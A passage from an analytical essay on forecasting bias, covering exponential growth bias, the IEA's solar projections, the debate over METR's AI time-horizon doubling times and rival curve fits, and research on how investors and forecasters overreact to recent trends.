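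The one exception was that people with more bias reported wearing masks more. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who go out more need masks more. That is plausible, but it means the results do not fit the simple idea that underestimating the epidemic makes people careless about everything.

The researchers say their study was not designed to establish cause. People who had already decided to ignore the rules may have paid less attention to how epidemics grow. The study also relied on self-reports, and people who broke the rules may not want to admit to antisocial behavior, a problem that *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing* (2020) discusses. Banerjee and colleagues found that people randomly assigned to see numbers instead of a graph made better predictions. But the questions about precautions covered the previous week, so the experiment could not show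 whether better predictions change behavior.

In the experiments reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* and a German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* (2021), correcting people's misperceptions of exponential growth or teaching them about it raised support for distancing. This is good evidence that the bias affects opinions, but people who support distancing may not practice it.

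Neither experience of exponential growth nor awareness of the bias reliably protected people from it. Participants in countries with at least 1,000 cases were more biased than those in countries with fewer than 100, although they had watched more of the growth. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that fatigue with precautions may be the reason, but the pandemic was only weeks old in many of these countries. Other differences between the national samples might explain the gap. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), 83% to 91% of participants who predicted case numbers thought other people's predictions would be too low, but the participants' own predictions were also too low.

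### Official projections of solar power

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, is often cited as an institution that made the furniture buyer's mistake despite having professional staff and computer models. For years, the central scenario in its main annual report, the *World Energy Outlook*, had the world adding solar panels at a fairly steady annual pace, while actual installations kept accelerating.

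The 2010 edition projected that solar capacity would reach about 180 gigawatts in 2024. Capacity was a little over 20 gigawatts at the end of 2009, so the projection implied adding roughly 10 gigawatts a year. The industry installed more than that in 2010, and capacity reached 180 gigawatts around the start of 2015. By the end of 2024, it was around 2,000 gigawatts, more than ten times the projection.

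The agency replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. The central scenario describes where the policies that governments have adopted or announced would lead. This is a fair point, especially for the early years, when solar power depended heavily on subsidies. If a subsidy is due to end and the scenario lets it end, installations will slow in the model even if everyone expects the government to renew the subsidy.

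But the reply doesn't fully answer the criticism. Many readers treat the central scenario as the agency's best guess, and a condition that fails in the same direction year after year makes it a poor guide for them. Solar costs also fell faster than the agency had assumed, which is not a matter of policy alone. And the agency does publish five-year forecasts of renewable energy under that name. In *Renewables 2022*, it raised its forecast of growth by about 30% in a single year. (In 2025 it revised the forecast down by about 5%, after policy changes in the United States and China.)

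The evidence doesn't justify blaming exponential growth bias for all of this. The agency's analysts did not extend the series by intuition, and cautious assumptions about policy, costs or electricity grids can produce a nearly straight line without any arithmetic error. There is also no otherwise identical agency with less-biased staff to compare it with. The agency had excellent feedback, since it learned the true figure every year. It updated its starting point each time, but for a long while it kept projecting too little growth from there.

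### How AI trends compare

AI trends resemble the solar case most closely. Researchers often publish measures of AI progress, and anyone who follows the field can fit an exponential curve to them in seconds. A forecaster who gets AI progress wrong is therefore more likely to have chosen the wrong assumptions than to have miscalculated compound growth. A government projection that assumed no change in chip spending or research methods would have the same weakness as the solar scenarios.

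A savings contract fixes the interest rate, so anyone who underestimates the balance is wrong. Early in an epidemic, each infected person infects several others, which is a good reason to expect cases to multiply until immunity or changes in behavior slow the spread. AI progress, by contrast, has no known growth law, and its causes are less well understood. Someone who predicts slower progress because they expect a shortage of data or computing power may be mistaken, but a low forecast alone is not evidence of bias.

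Measures of AI progress are also less consistent. A gigawatt meant the same thing in 2010 as in 2024, but an AI model's time horizon depends on which tasks the testers choose. Borrowers who are unsure about a loan can also find an adviser who knows the right answer, while no adviser knows the right answer about the future of AI.

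## When the growth rate itself changes

If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, the growth rate of AI ability depends on how capable those systems already are. Ord's equation can describe this feedback, with r written as 1 + ε:

dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)

Here A is the level of AI ability, k sets the pace, and ε (epsilon) is the strength of the feedback after allowing for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If A stands for algorithmic efficiency, 1 + ε is also the elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues use. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

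(1/A) dA/dt = kA^ε

Growth is therefore exponential when ε is 0, faster than exponential when ε is above 0, and slower than exponential when ε is below 0. Each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before.

Small differences in ε matter a great deal over many doublings. In every row below, the first doubling takes seven months.

| Speed of improvement when A doubles | ε | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 12 doublings |
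| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 times as fast | −0.32 | 25% longer | 32 years |
| 2 times as fast | 0 | the same | 7 years |
| 2.2 times as fast | 0.15 | 10% shorter | 4.2 years |

Researchers would struggle to measure ε precisely enough to choose between these rows, because they would have to separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff.

### Why a straight line on a logarithmic chart can be too low

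In the last row, the doublings take 7 months, 6.3 months, 5.67 months and so on, and the first n take 70(1 − 0.9^n) months in total. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected every later one to take seven months would draw a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

| Doublings so far | Months elapsed | Actual rise | Forecast rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 13.3 | 4-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 4 | 24.1 | 16-fold | 11-fold |
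| 8 | 39.9 | 256-fold | 52-fold |
| 12 | 50.2 | 4,096-fold | 145-fold |

The forecast is only 7% too low after 13 months, but after 50 months it is less than 4% of the true value.

Updating the forecast reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The twelfth doubling takes 2.2 months. A forecaster who extends that pace for another eight months expects a 13-fold rise, while the actual rise is 32-fold. The forecaster is linearizing again, this time with the logarithm of the quantity, so even someone who understands compound interest perfectly can make this mistake.

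The claim that people would underestimate self-accelerating growth in this way is an inference from the equation and from experiments on simpler growth. The students Wagenaar and Timmers tested gave much the same answers whatever the growth rate. People who respond so little to the growth rate seem unlikely to notice that it is rising, or to allow for the rise if they do.

### Why early data fit several curves

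None of this shows that AI progress is super-exponential, and a few years of data may not be enough to tell whether it is. The three curves below all start at 1 and first double after about seven months. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100, and the super-exponential curve is the example above.

| Month | Logistic | Exponential | Super-exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
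| 14 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 28 | 14 | 16 | 29 |
| 42 | 39 | 64 | 415 |
| 56 | 72 | 256 | about 40,000 |

At month 14, the highest curve is only 12% above the lowest. If each measurement could be off by a factor of two, even data from month 28 would barely distinguish the curves. The ceiling is even harder to estimate, because raising it from 100 to 1,000 changes the logistic value at month 14 by less than 3%. METR gives a similar reason for distrusting logistic fits to its time horizons, which is that small differences in data from the early part of the curve lead to very different ceilings.

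*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four different growth curves fit METR's data about equally well, including when scored on how well they predict results left out of the fit. However, their forecasts differ greatly.

### The time horizon series

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates were shorter. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Early in 2026, METR released a new version of its test with more long tasks, and the doubling time on that version was about four months. In November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported 3.6 months.

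| Period or test version | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Early 2026 version | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models reached up to 27 hours in the November update. At the original seven-month pace, an hour would have grown to about seven. (The two endpoints alone imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, but METR changed the tasks in between.)

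A series like this could come from a steadily rising growth rate or from a single jump to a faster exponential around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Later estimates of the doubling time may also be shorter partly because they give less weight to the slow early years. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR examined the separate question of whether AI itself is causing the speedup.

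Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers have focused and a computer can check the answers. On the fourth, models had no outside tools, and Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

*METR Time Horizons* argued that the faster pace would probably end in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the speedup to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and predicted that progress would slow once this training took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November figure works out to tenfold growth a year, the pace *METR Time Horizons* had described, so no slowdown was visible by then.

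METR tested for super-exponential growth in its March 2025 paper. An exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This is reasonable evidence against strong acceleration before 2025, but the comparison predates the fastest doublings.

Future data should gradually show whether growth sped up once or is still accelerating. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the horizon will rise about tenfold in a year and 100-fold in two. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon will rise 21-fold in a year and about 7,200-fold in two. After one year, the two paths differ by only a factor of about two, and the estimate for a single model can be uncertain by much more than that. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95%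 confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Data on many models would reduce the uncertainty about the trend.

The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. METR also tested work that requires more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' new tests of AI ability useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. Still, ε depends on the whole research process, including decisions about what to study, so feedback could be weak despite a short doubling time for coding if judgment remains the bottleneck.

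### A logistic curve through the same data

Some researchers doubt that the growth was exponential even before 2026. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which the yearly gains shrink, fell on June 6, 2025. They concluded that a plateau was about as plausible as continued exponential growth.

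Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for this. In their second model, a system's horizon depends on its base ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, and each follows its own logistic curve. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. When one technology levels off, another can take over, so the product may look exponential for years, but only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. They say that substantial work is still needed to validate the assumption that the two factors multiply.

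On their measure, the simple logistic curve fit far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. The comparison favors the logistic curve because the two fits define error differently. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, so its fit depends on percentage errors. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon itself. With horizons in minutes, a 10% miss on a two-hour horizon adds 144 to the sum of squared errors, while an estimate ten times too low for a two-minute horizon adds about 3. The early models therefore barely affect the logistic fit, and the curve mostly describes 2024 and 2025. Percentage errors are the better choice for testing whether percentage growth is constant. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is unfair for this reason, and that they could judge the curves only on the data used to fit them.

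Later AI models exceeded the logistic curve's ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection date and had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. In early 2026, even the lower bound of Opus 4.6's confidence interval was above that. The two-part model stayed close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened, but by November public AI models were well above even the exponential.

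These results rule out the ceiling that Ge and colleagues fitted, but a much higher ceiling would still fit everything METR has measured. Ge and colleagues presented their curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a forecast itself, and the data available at the end of 2025 were consistent with both their curve and an exponential.

### Whether the time horizon is a good scale

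Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose AI ability rises by the same amount every year, and each yearly rise doubles the length of task a model can complete, known as its time horizon. Ability then grows linearly while the time horizon grows exponentially.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI ability has no valid interval scale, meaning a scale like Celsius on which every unit is the same size. A higher test score suggests that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Lewis found that a model's time horizon doubles with about every six percentage points added to the share of METR's tasks it completes. The same results can therefore look like steady growth when measured by the share of tasks completed, or exponential growth when measured by time horizon.

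Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from how people work. The time a person needs seems to rise exponentially as tasks get harder for them, and a more able person finishes in a fraction of the time. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outside testers on tasks taken from METR's code, which the engineers already knew, but few people would conclude that they were ten times as able.

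Treating the horizon as a direct measure of ability also leads to strange conclusions. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which would make one version update a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. The same is true of any quantity that more than doubles in one step. The example is a good reason not to equate task length with ability, but it is not evidence that task lengths are growing more slowly than METR reports.

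Task length can be useful even if it isn't the same as ability. A company that wants to know when AI could handle a week-long programming project can use the trend directly, as long as the project resembles METR's tasks. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messier tasks.

Lewis's argument matters more for the feedback equation, because changing the scale used to measure ability changes ε and can change whether growth counts as super-exponential. Predictions with dates, such as that AI will complete month-long software tasks by 2028, are easier to check than claims about the shape of a curve, because they are right or wrong however anyone defines ability.

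A kink in the measurement scale can create a sudden change in the measured growth rate, though a smooth rescaling cannot. Lewis thinks such a kink may explain part of the acceleration in 2024. METR's test joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and leading models moved from the first set to the second at about that time. Long tasks consist of many steps, so small gains in reliability have a large effect. For example, if a model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 97%, its chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from 36% to 54%. Scores could therefore start rising faster even if the underlying progress was steady.

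In support of this, Lewis points out that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%. METR's method fits a single curve to short and long tasks, and better results on the short ones make the curve steeper, which moves the 50% point down. METR had acknowledged a related weakness in January 2026. Because the curve has only two parameters, better performance on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. METR said that a more flexible curve would be better, but that it had wanted a method people could easily understand.

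In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted such a curve to METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This would have made progress look fast after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, while the leading models' horizons were rising toward 30 minutes. By March 2025 the leading models' horizons were near an hour, so the easy range does not explain the fast doublings since then. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

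### How reliable the doubling time is

The human completion times are a weak point in these estimates. METR typically had about four people attempt each task and averaged only the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) tested how much this matters.

| | Effect |
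| --- | --- |
| Including uncertainty about human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Counting failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| A systematic error as large as the variation between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling times change by less than 10% |

An error that affects all tasks by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. Even an error of a factor of 2.3 corresponds to only about four months of growth at the November pace.

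An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those people would have finished faster, so the hard tasks would look shorter than they should, and true growth would be faster than measured.

In March, METR (2026) found a different error in its own work. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR warned that, as models mastered most of its tasks, the results were becoming more sensitive to such choices. In May it added that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update should help.

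However, a 20% reduction offsets only a little more than a month of growth at the November pace. If the true doubling time were seven months, errors would have to inflate the latest horizons about 6.5-fold relative to the earliest to make it look like 3.6 months from March 2025 to November 2026.

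## When people extrapolate too much

People also make the opposite mistake and project recent changes too far into the future. Economists call forecasts that project recent changes extrapolative expectations. In a simple version, a forecaster who has seen the value x₀ and then x₁ predicts that the next value will be

x₁ + φ(x₁ − x₀)

where φ (phi) is the share of the latest change that the forecaster expects to see again. A forecaster with φ = 0 expects no change, and one with φ = 1 extends the latest change in a straight line.

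The best value of φ depends on the process. It is 0 for a quantity that moves at random, as share prices roughly do, and 1 + g for a quantity that grows at a constant rate g, which means 2 for something that doubles every period. Someone who always uses φ = 1 will therefore overestimate how much further a rising share price will rise and underestimate how much further an epidemic will spread.

### Investors' expectations

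The best-known evidence of excessive extrapolation comes from the stock market. Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, collected six surveys of what American investors, finance chiefs, newsletter writers and consumers expected from the market between 1963 and 2011. People expected higher returns after the market had risen. In the Gallup survey, a 20% rise over the past year raised the return investors expected over the next year by about 1.8 percentage points. Across the six surveys, a return from a year earlier affected expectations only about a tenth as much as the latest quarter's return.

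The investors Gallup surveyed were most optimistic in January 2000, when they expected returns of about 14%, two months before the market began a long fall. They were most pessimistic in February 2009, when they expected about 4%, a month before the market began a long recovery.

When Gallup's investors expected one more percentage point of return, the market's return relative to safe assets was about 2 points lower over the next year and 7.5 points lower over the next three. The one-year figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but Greenwood and Shleifer could reject the value of +1 that accurate expectations would produce. The three-year result is much stronger statistically. But the Gallup series began in 1996, so it covers only about five separate three-year periods, and two crashes dominate them.

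Economists often distrust surveys, because respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly and may misread the questions. Greenwood and Shleifer reply that the surveys largely agreed with one another and that people acted on their answers, putting more money into stock funds when they reported higher expectations. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) list three other studies that found investors more optimistic in good times.

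After a 20% gain, these investors raised their expectations by 1.8 points, less than a tenth of the gain. A straight-line extrapolation would have projected the full 20% again. Even the investors' smaller adjustment was too much, because high expectations tended to precede low returns. A cautious forecast can still be an overreaction if the trend behind it has no tendency to continue.

### Diagnostic expectations

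Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2017), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, trace this kind of overreaction to a habit that Tversky and Kahneman called representativeness. People overestimate how common a trait is in a group when the trait is more common there than elsewhere. For example, about 10% of Irish people have red hair, compared with about 1% of people worldwide, so red hair comes to mind easily when people think of the Irish, and they overestimate how many have it. Most Irish people have brown or blond hair, but those colours come to mind less easily because they are also common in other countries.

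Applied to forecasting, the idea is that good news brings to mind the good outcomes that have just become more likely. People then give those outcomes too much weight. The formula for the resulting forecast is

F = E_new + θ(E_new − E_old)

Here E_old is the best possible forecast before the news, E_new is the best possible forecast after it, and θ (theta) is the strength of the overreaction. A person with θ = 0 forecasts correctly.

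Suppose the best forecast of a company's sales growth next year is 10%, and good news raises it to 14%. An analyst with θ = 0.5 will predict 14 + 0.5 × (14 − 10) = 16%. If no more news arrives before the next forecast, E_old and E_new are both 14%, so the analyst's prediction falls back to 14% even though nothing bad has happened. Bordalo and colleagues use this to explain how a lending boom can end without any bad news about the economy.

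Bordalo and colleagues' own evidence concerns credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with the government. They studied the average forecast of about 40 financial institutions from 1999 to 2014. When the spread had been one point higher than usual over the past year, it was about 0.4 points higher than usual over the next year, but the forecasters expected about 0.65. The forecasters were right that a high spread tends to last for a while, but they overestimated how much of it would. Bordalo and colleagues say they did not have enough data for a stringent test.

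### Measuring overreaction from forecast revisions

Researchers who study real forecasts rarely know what the best possible forecast was at the time. They can still find out whether forecasters change their minds too much or too little. The economists Coibion and Gorodnichenko popularized a test in 2015 that checks whether forecast revisions predict forecast errors:

x − F_new = a + b(F_new − F_old) + noise

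The left side is the error, which is the outcome x minus the latest forecast. The bracket on the right is the revision, and the researcher estimates a and b from many forecasts. If forecasters use their information well, their revisions do not predict their errors, so b is zero.

The analyst in the sales example raised the forecast from 10% to 16%. Growth then averaged 14%, so a revision of +6 came with an error of −2, and b is −1/3. A more stubborn analyst who moved only from 10% to 12% would have a revision of +2 and an error of +2, so b would be +1. A negative b indicates overreaction, and a positive b indicates underreaction.

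Professional forecasters make both errors. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied the test to individual forecasts of 22 economic and financial series and mostly found overreaction. Stock analysts who forecast companies' sales, however, mostly underreact.

The answer also depends on whether researchers measure individual forecasts or a group's average. *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo, 2025) reports an experiment in which individuals overreacted, but the average forecast underreacted when people saw different private signals. This can happen because each person responds only to their own signal. If ten people each hold a tenth of the evidence, all ten can overreact to their own part while the average forecast still moves less than the combined evidence justifies.

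Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that after a shock to the whole economy, forecasts moved too little at first and overshot later. Whether forecasters appear to underreact or overreact therefore also depends on whether a test covers the first few months or a later period.

Mistakes in recording forecasts bias the test toward a finding of overreaction. If a forecaster means to write 12 but writes 13, the slip raises the revision by one and lowers the error by one, which pushes b down even if the forecaster's judgment is perfect. The test also works badly for quantities that are nearly unpredictable, because good forecasters hardly revise their forecasts of them.

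### An experiment with known random processes

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, avoided these problems by generating the series themselves. Each new value followed the rule

x_next = ρx + ε

where ρ (rho) is the persistence, or the share of the current value that carries over on average, and ε is a random shock with a standard deviation of 20. When ρ is below 1, the series fluctuates around zero. When ρ is 1, it wanders with no tendency to return.

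In a 2021 draft, Afrouzi and colleagues report that they recruited 207 people online and showed each of them 40 values from one series. Participants then made forecasts for 40 rounds, saw the true value after each round, and earned more for accurate forecasts. The researchers estimated how strongly the forecasts followed the latest value. The last two columns show their estimates applied to a latest value of 40.

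| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Best forecast | Typical forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 8 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 32 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 40 | 40 |

In the first row, the latest value is useless for predicting the next one, but people still expected almost half of it to persist. The error shrank as the true persistence rose and had nearly vanished by the last row. People did notice the difference between the series, since their forecasts followed the latest value more closely when persistence was higher, but they did not adjust enough.

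Technical knowledge made no visible difference. In another experiment, the researchers told half of a group of 204 electrical engineering and computer science students at MIT what kind of equation generated the series, but not the value of ρ. Those students overreacted about as much as the others.

The formula for diagnostic expectations cannot explain the first row. When ρ is 0, the latest value does not change the best forecast of the next one, so E_new equals E_old and the formula predicts no overreaction. Simple extrapolative rules predict too much overreaction at the top of the table, because they predict about the same implied persistence for every series.

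Afrouzi and colleagues suggest that the cause is what people have in mind when they forecast. The latest value comes to mind without effort, while recalling and combining older values takes work. People therefore lean on the latest value when they judge the long-run average of the series. Someone who believes that this average is m should predict, for h periods ahead,

ρ^h x + (1 − ρ^h)m

Suppose the true average is zero, but a person's estimate of it, m, is half of the latest value, x. If ρ is 0.8, the person's forecast for the next period is 0.9x instead of the correct 0.8x. For ten periods ahead, it is 0.55x instead of 0.11x. The results in the table fit an m between 45% and 63% of the latest value. A wrong belief about the average matters more when little of the current value will persist, so the theory predicts more overreaction for less persistent series and for longer forecasts.

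Forecasts five and ten periods ahead did show more overreaction. This counts against the simpler idea that people only misjudge persistence (ρ). Someone who mistook a ρ of 0.2 for 0.62 would expect less than 1% of the current value to remain after ten periods, so their ten-period forecast would be nearly right.

The researchers tested the explanation more directly by changing the screen in two ways. In one version they drew a red line at zero, and in another they made people click on the value from ten periods earlier before forecasting. Both changes reduced overreaction, which is good evidence that attention plays a role, although a line at zero also hints at the right answer.

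Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) have since modified diagnostic expectations so that people overreact more to weaker signals and at longer horizons. In their model, people are also too confident in their forecasts.

### Price bubbles in the laboratory

None of the series in the Afrouzi experiments grew steadily. Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012), in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments*, studied prices that did. They reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which six groups of six people forecast the price of an imaginary asset over 50 periods. The asset paid a dividend of 3 per period, and the interest rate was 5%. The price in each period came from the group's average forecast F of the next price:

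p = (F + 3)/1.05

If everybody forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the dividends are worth (3/0.05). If everybody forecasts 200, the price is about 193. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts, so guessing what the others would guess paid better than working out what the asset was worth.

Bubbles formed in five of the six groups, and three lasted long enough for a detailed analysis. Hüsler and colleagues measured the excess price y, meaning the price minus 60, and fitted its growth with

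log(y_new/y_old) = a + by_old

The excess grows exponentially if b is zero, and its growth rate rises with the price if b is positive. In all three groups, growth was roughly exponential early in the bubble, and b became significantly positive later. People seemed to base their expectations more on how high the price was than on how fast it had just risen.

Hüsler and colleagues illustrate how hard this is to see early on. Both paths below start with an excess of 60 that grows by about 10% per period.

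| Period | Constant growth rate | Rising growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 156 | 156 |
| 20 | 404 | 483 |
| 23 | 537 | 739 |

The evidence comes from only three groups, and in one of them a participant apparently misplaced a decimal point, which briefly interrupted the bubble. Still, the experimenters controlled all the information, so outside news cannot explain the acceleration.

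These bubbles are consistent with exponential growth bias because participants valued the asset far too highly but still underestimated its next price. The price equation implies that the average forecast of the next period's excess is always 1.05 times the current excess, so the average forecast was too low whenever the bubble grew faster than 5% per period.

A bubble also needs feedback in which a forecast helps bring about what it predicts. This happens with share prices in AI companies but mostly not with the abilities of AI models, except that optimistic investors pay for more chips and researchers.

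### Trend damping and its defense

When people continue a trend by eye, they usually draw it less steep than it has been. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested three explanations. People might start from the latest value and adjust too little. They might make their forecasts closer to the average of the other trends in the same experiment. Or they might have learned from experience that trends tend to fade.

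In the first experiment, 662 people (after exclusions) saw graphs of a company's sales over 50 periods and predicted the next eight. Some of the curves were speeding up and others were slowing down. People damped most of the accelerating curves, but they continued the most strongly slowing curves too steeply, an error Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping. Insufficient adjustment from the latest value is a poor explanation for anti-damping, because these people adjusted too far. Noisier data mostly made both errors larger.

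A second experiment found the same pattern with straight lines, with people underestimating the steep ones and overestimating the shallow ones. They also gave higher forecasts for the same line if the other lines they saw were steep. In a third experiment, each person saw just one series, so other trends could not influence their forecasts. People still damped accelerating and linear trends and continued slowing ones too steeply, though the second effect was weaker.

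Harvey and Reimers conclude that people expect trends to have a typical steepness and pull their forecasts toward it. They cite a study by the psychologist Gideon Keren in which Canadians and Israelis forecast exponentially rising food prices. Both groups underestimated the growth, but the Israelis, who had lived with higher inflation, underestimated it much less. This fits the theory, although the countries also differed in other ways.

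They also argue that the expectation is sensible, because populations, tumors and new technologies often follow logistic curves. Forecasting competitions support this view. In tests on 1,001 real time series, and later on 3,003, long-range statistical forecasts were more accurate when they were based on the assumption that trends would weaken.

Damping helped with the average series in those competitions, but it could still make forecasts worse for an unusual one. Damping the yearly additions of solar panels, for example, would have made the official projections even worse. The defense of damping also doesn't apply to the low forecasts that Wagenaar and Timmers collected, because they had told their students to assume that nothing would hold the process back.

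How much a damped forecast falls short also depends on what the forecaster damps. Suppose a quantity has just doubled in one period. The table shows four forecasts of how many times larger it will become. Damping here means making each step 10% smaller than the one before.

| Forecast | After 3 periods | After 10 periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps doubling | 8 | 1,024 |
| Doubling, damped on a logarithmic scale | 5.4 | 58 |
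| Latest rise repeated in a straight line | 2.5 | 6 |
| Latest rise repeated, damped | 2.2 | 3.9 |

The second forecaster understands compounding and expects it to weaken, which is reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. The last two forecasters have not allowed for compounding at all, and a general belief that trends fade does not by itself justify such a large reduction.

### Which error to expect

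When the growth rate is known, a wrong forecast is clearly an error, usually an underestimate of the kind that Levy and Tasoff's α measures. A forecast from a noisy series is harder to judge because it may be too low under one growth law that fits the data and right under another.

The experiments suggest the following pattern.

| Situation | Likely error |
| --- | --- |
| The growth rate is known and constant | Forecast too low, especially over long periods |
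| A series is rising steeply and keeps compounding | Forecast too low |
| A trend is shallow or already slowing | Forecast too high |
| A value or growth rate is temporarily far from its average | Forecast too close to the latest figure |
| Many people each hold part of the news | Average forecast moves too little at first and may overshoot later |

Several of these situations can apply to AI at once. The time horizon has been compounding, so people are likely to underestimate its future level. But estimates of its growth rate are noisy, and if the estimated rate is unusually high for a few months, people are likely to expect too much of the increase to last.

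Suppose the horizon normally doubles every four months, but a temporary burst of progress has just doubled it in three, and the usual pace will now return. The table compares how much four people expect the horizon to grow from here.

| Forecast | After 1 year | After 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns to the usual pace (correct) | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| Expects 45% of the speedup to last | 11-fold | 119-fold |
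| Expects all of the speedup to last | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| Repeats the latest rise in a straight line | 3-fold | 5-fold |

The 45% comes from participants in the Afrouzi study who saw a series with no persistence, and people may treat growth rates differently. If they don't, overreaction makes the two-year forecast too high by a factor of almost 2, while extrapolating in a straight line makes it too low by a factor of about 13. Failing to compound is the larger error here because the growth continues. If AI progress stalled immediately after the burst, the straight-line forecast would be too high by a factor of 5, and the forecast that extrapolated the whole speedup would be too high by a factor of 256.

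A single new model is an even weaker signal than a few months of growth, as the wide confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals* (Lawrence and Makridakis, 1989), 350 business students took too little account of randomness when judging the uncertainty of their forecasts. This resembles system neglect, the tendency to react to a signal while giving too little weight to how noisy its source is. People who follow AI releases may therefore swing between expecting a takeoff and a plateau, even if the underlying trend has hardly changed.

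The same person can make both errors. Someone impressed by a new model may overestimate how much the pace has changed and still find it hard to believe where the old pace would lead in three years. Correcting only the first error would make that person's forecast worse. Correcting only the second would be risky too, because some AI forecasts have overshot. Forecasters can separate the two errors by estimating the growth rate from many models, stating how much they expect it to fall and why, and then calculating the future level.

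## Detecting that a trend has changed

Judging whether AI research has begun to accelerate itself partly means judging whether the process behind the measurements has changed. A fast few months could be the start of a faster trend or chance variation around the old one. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) gives business examples of both missing a real change and reacting to one that hasn't happened. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its lead in the American market as a result. In the late 1980s, Xerox moved resources into X-ray chip manufacturing because Japanese firms seemed to be switching to it, but the industry never made the switch.

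### The correct calculation

Suppose AI progress has a 5% chance each quarter of shifting permanently to a faster trend. An imperfect measure reads "fast" in 75% of quarters after the shift and 25% before it, so a fast reading is three times as likely after the shift. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, a fast reading multiplies the odds of a shift by three and a slow reading divides them by three.

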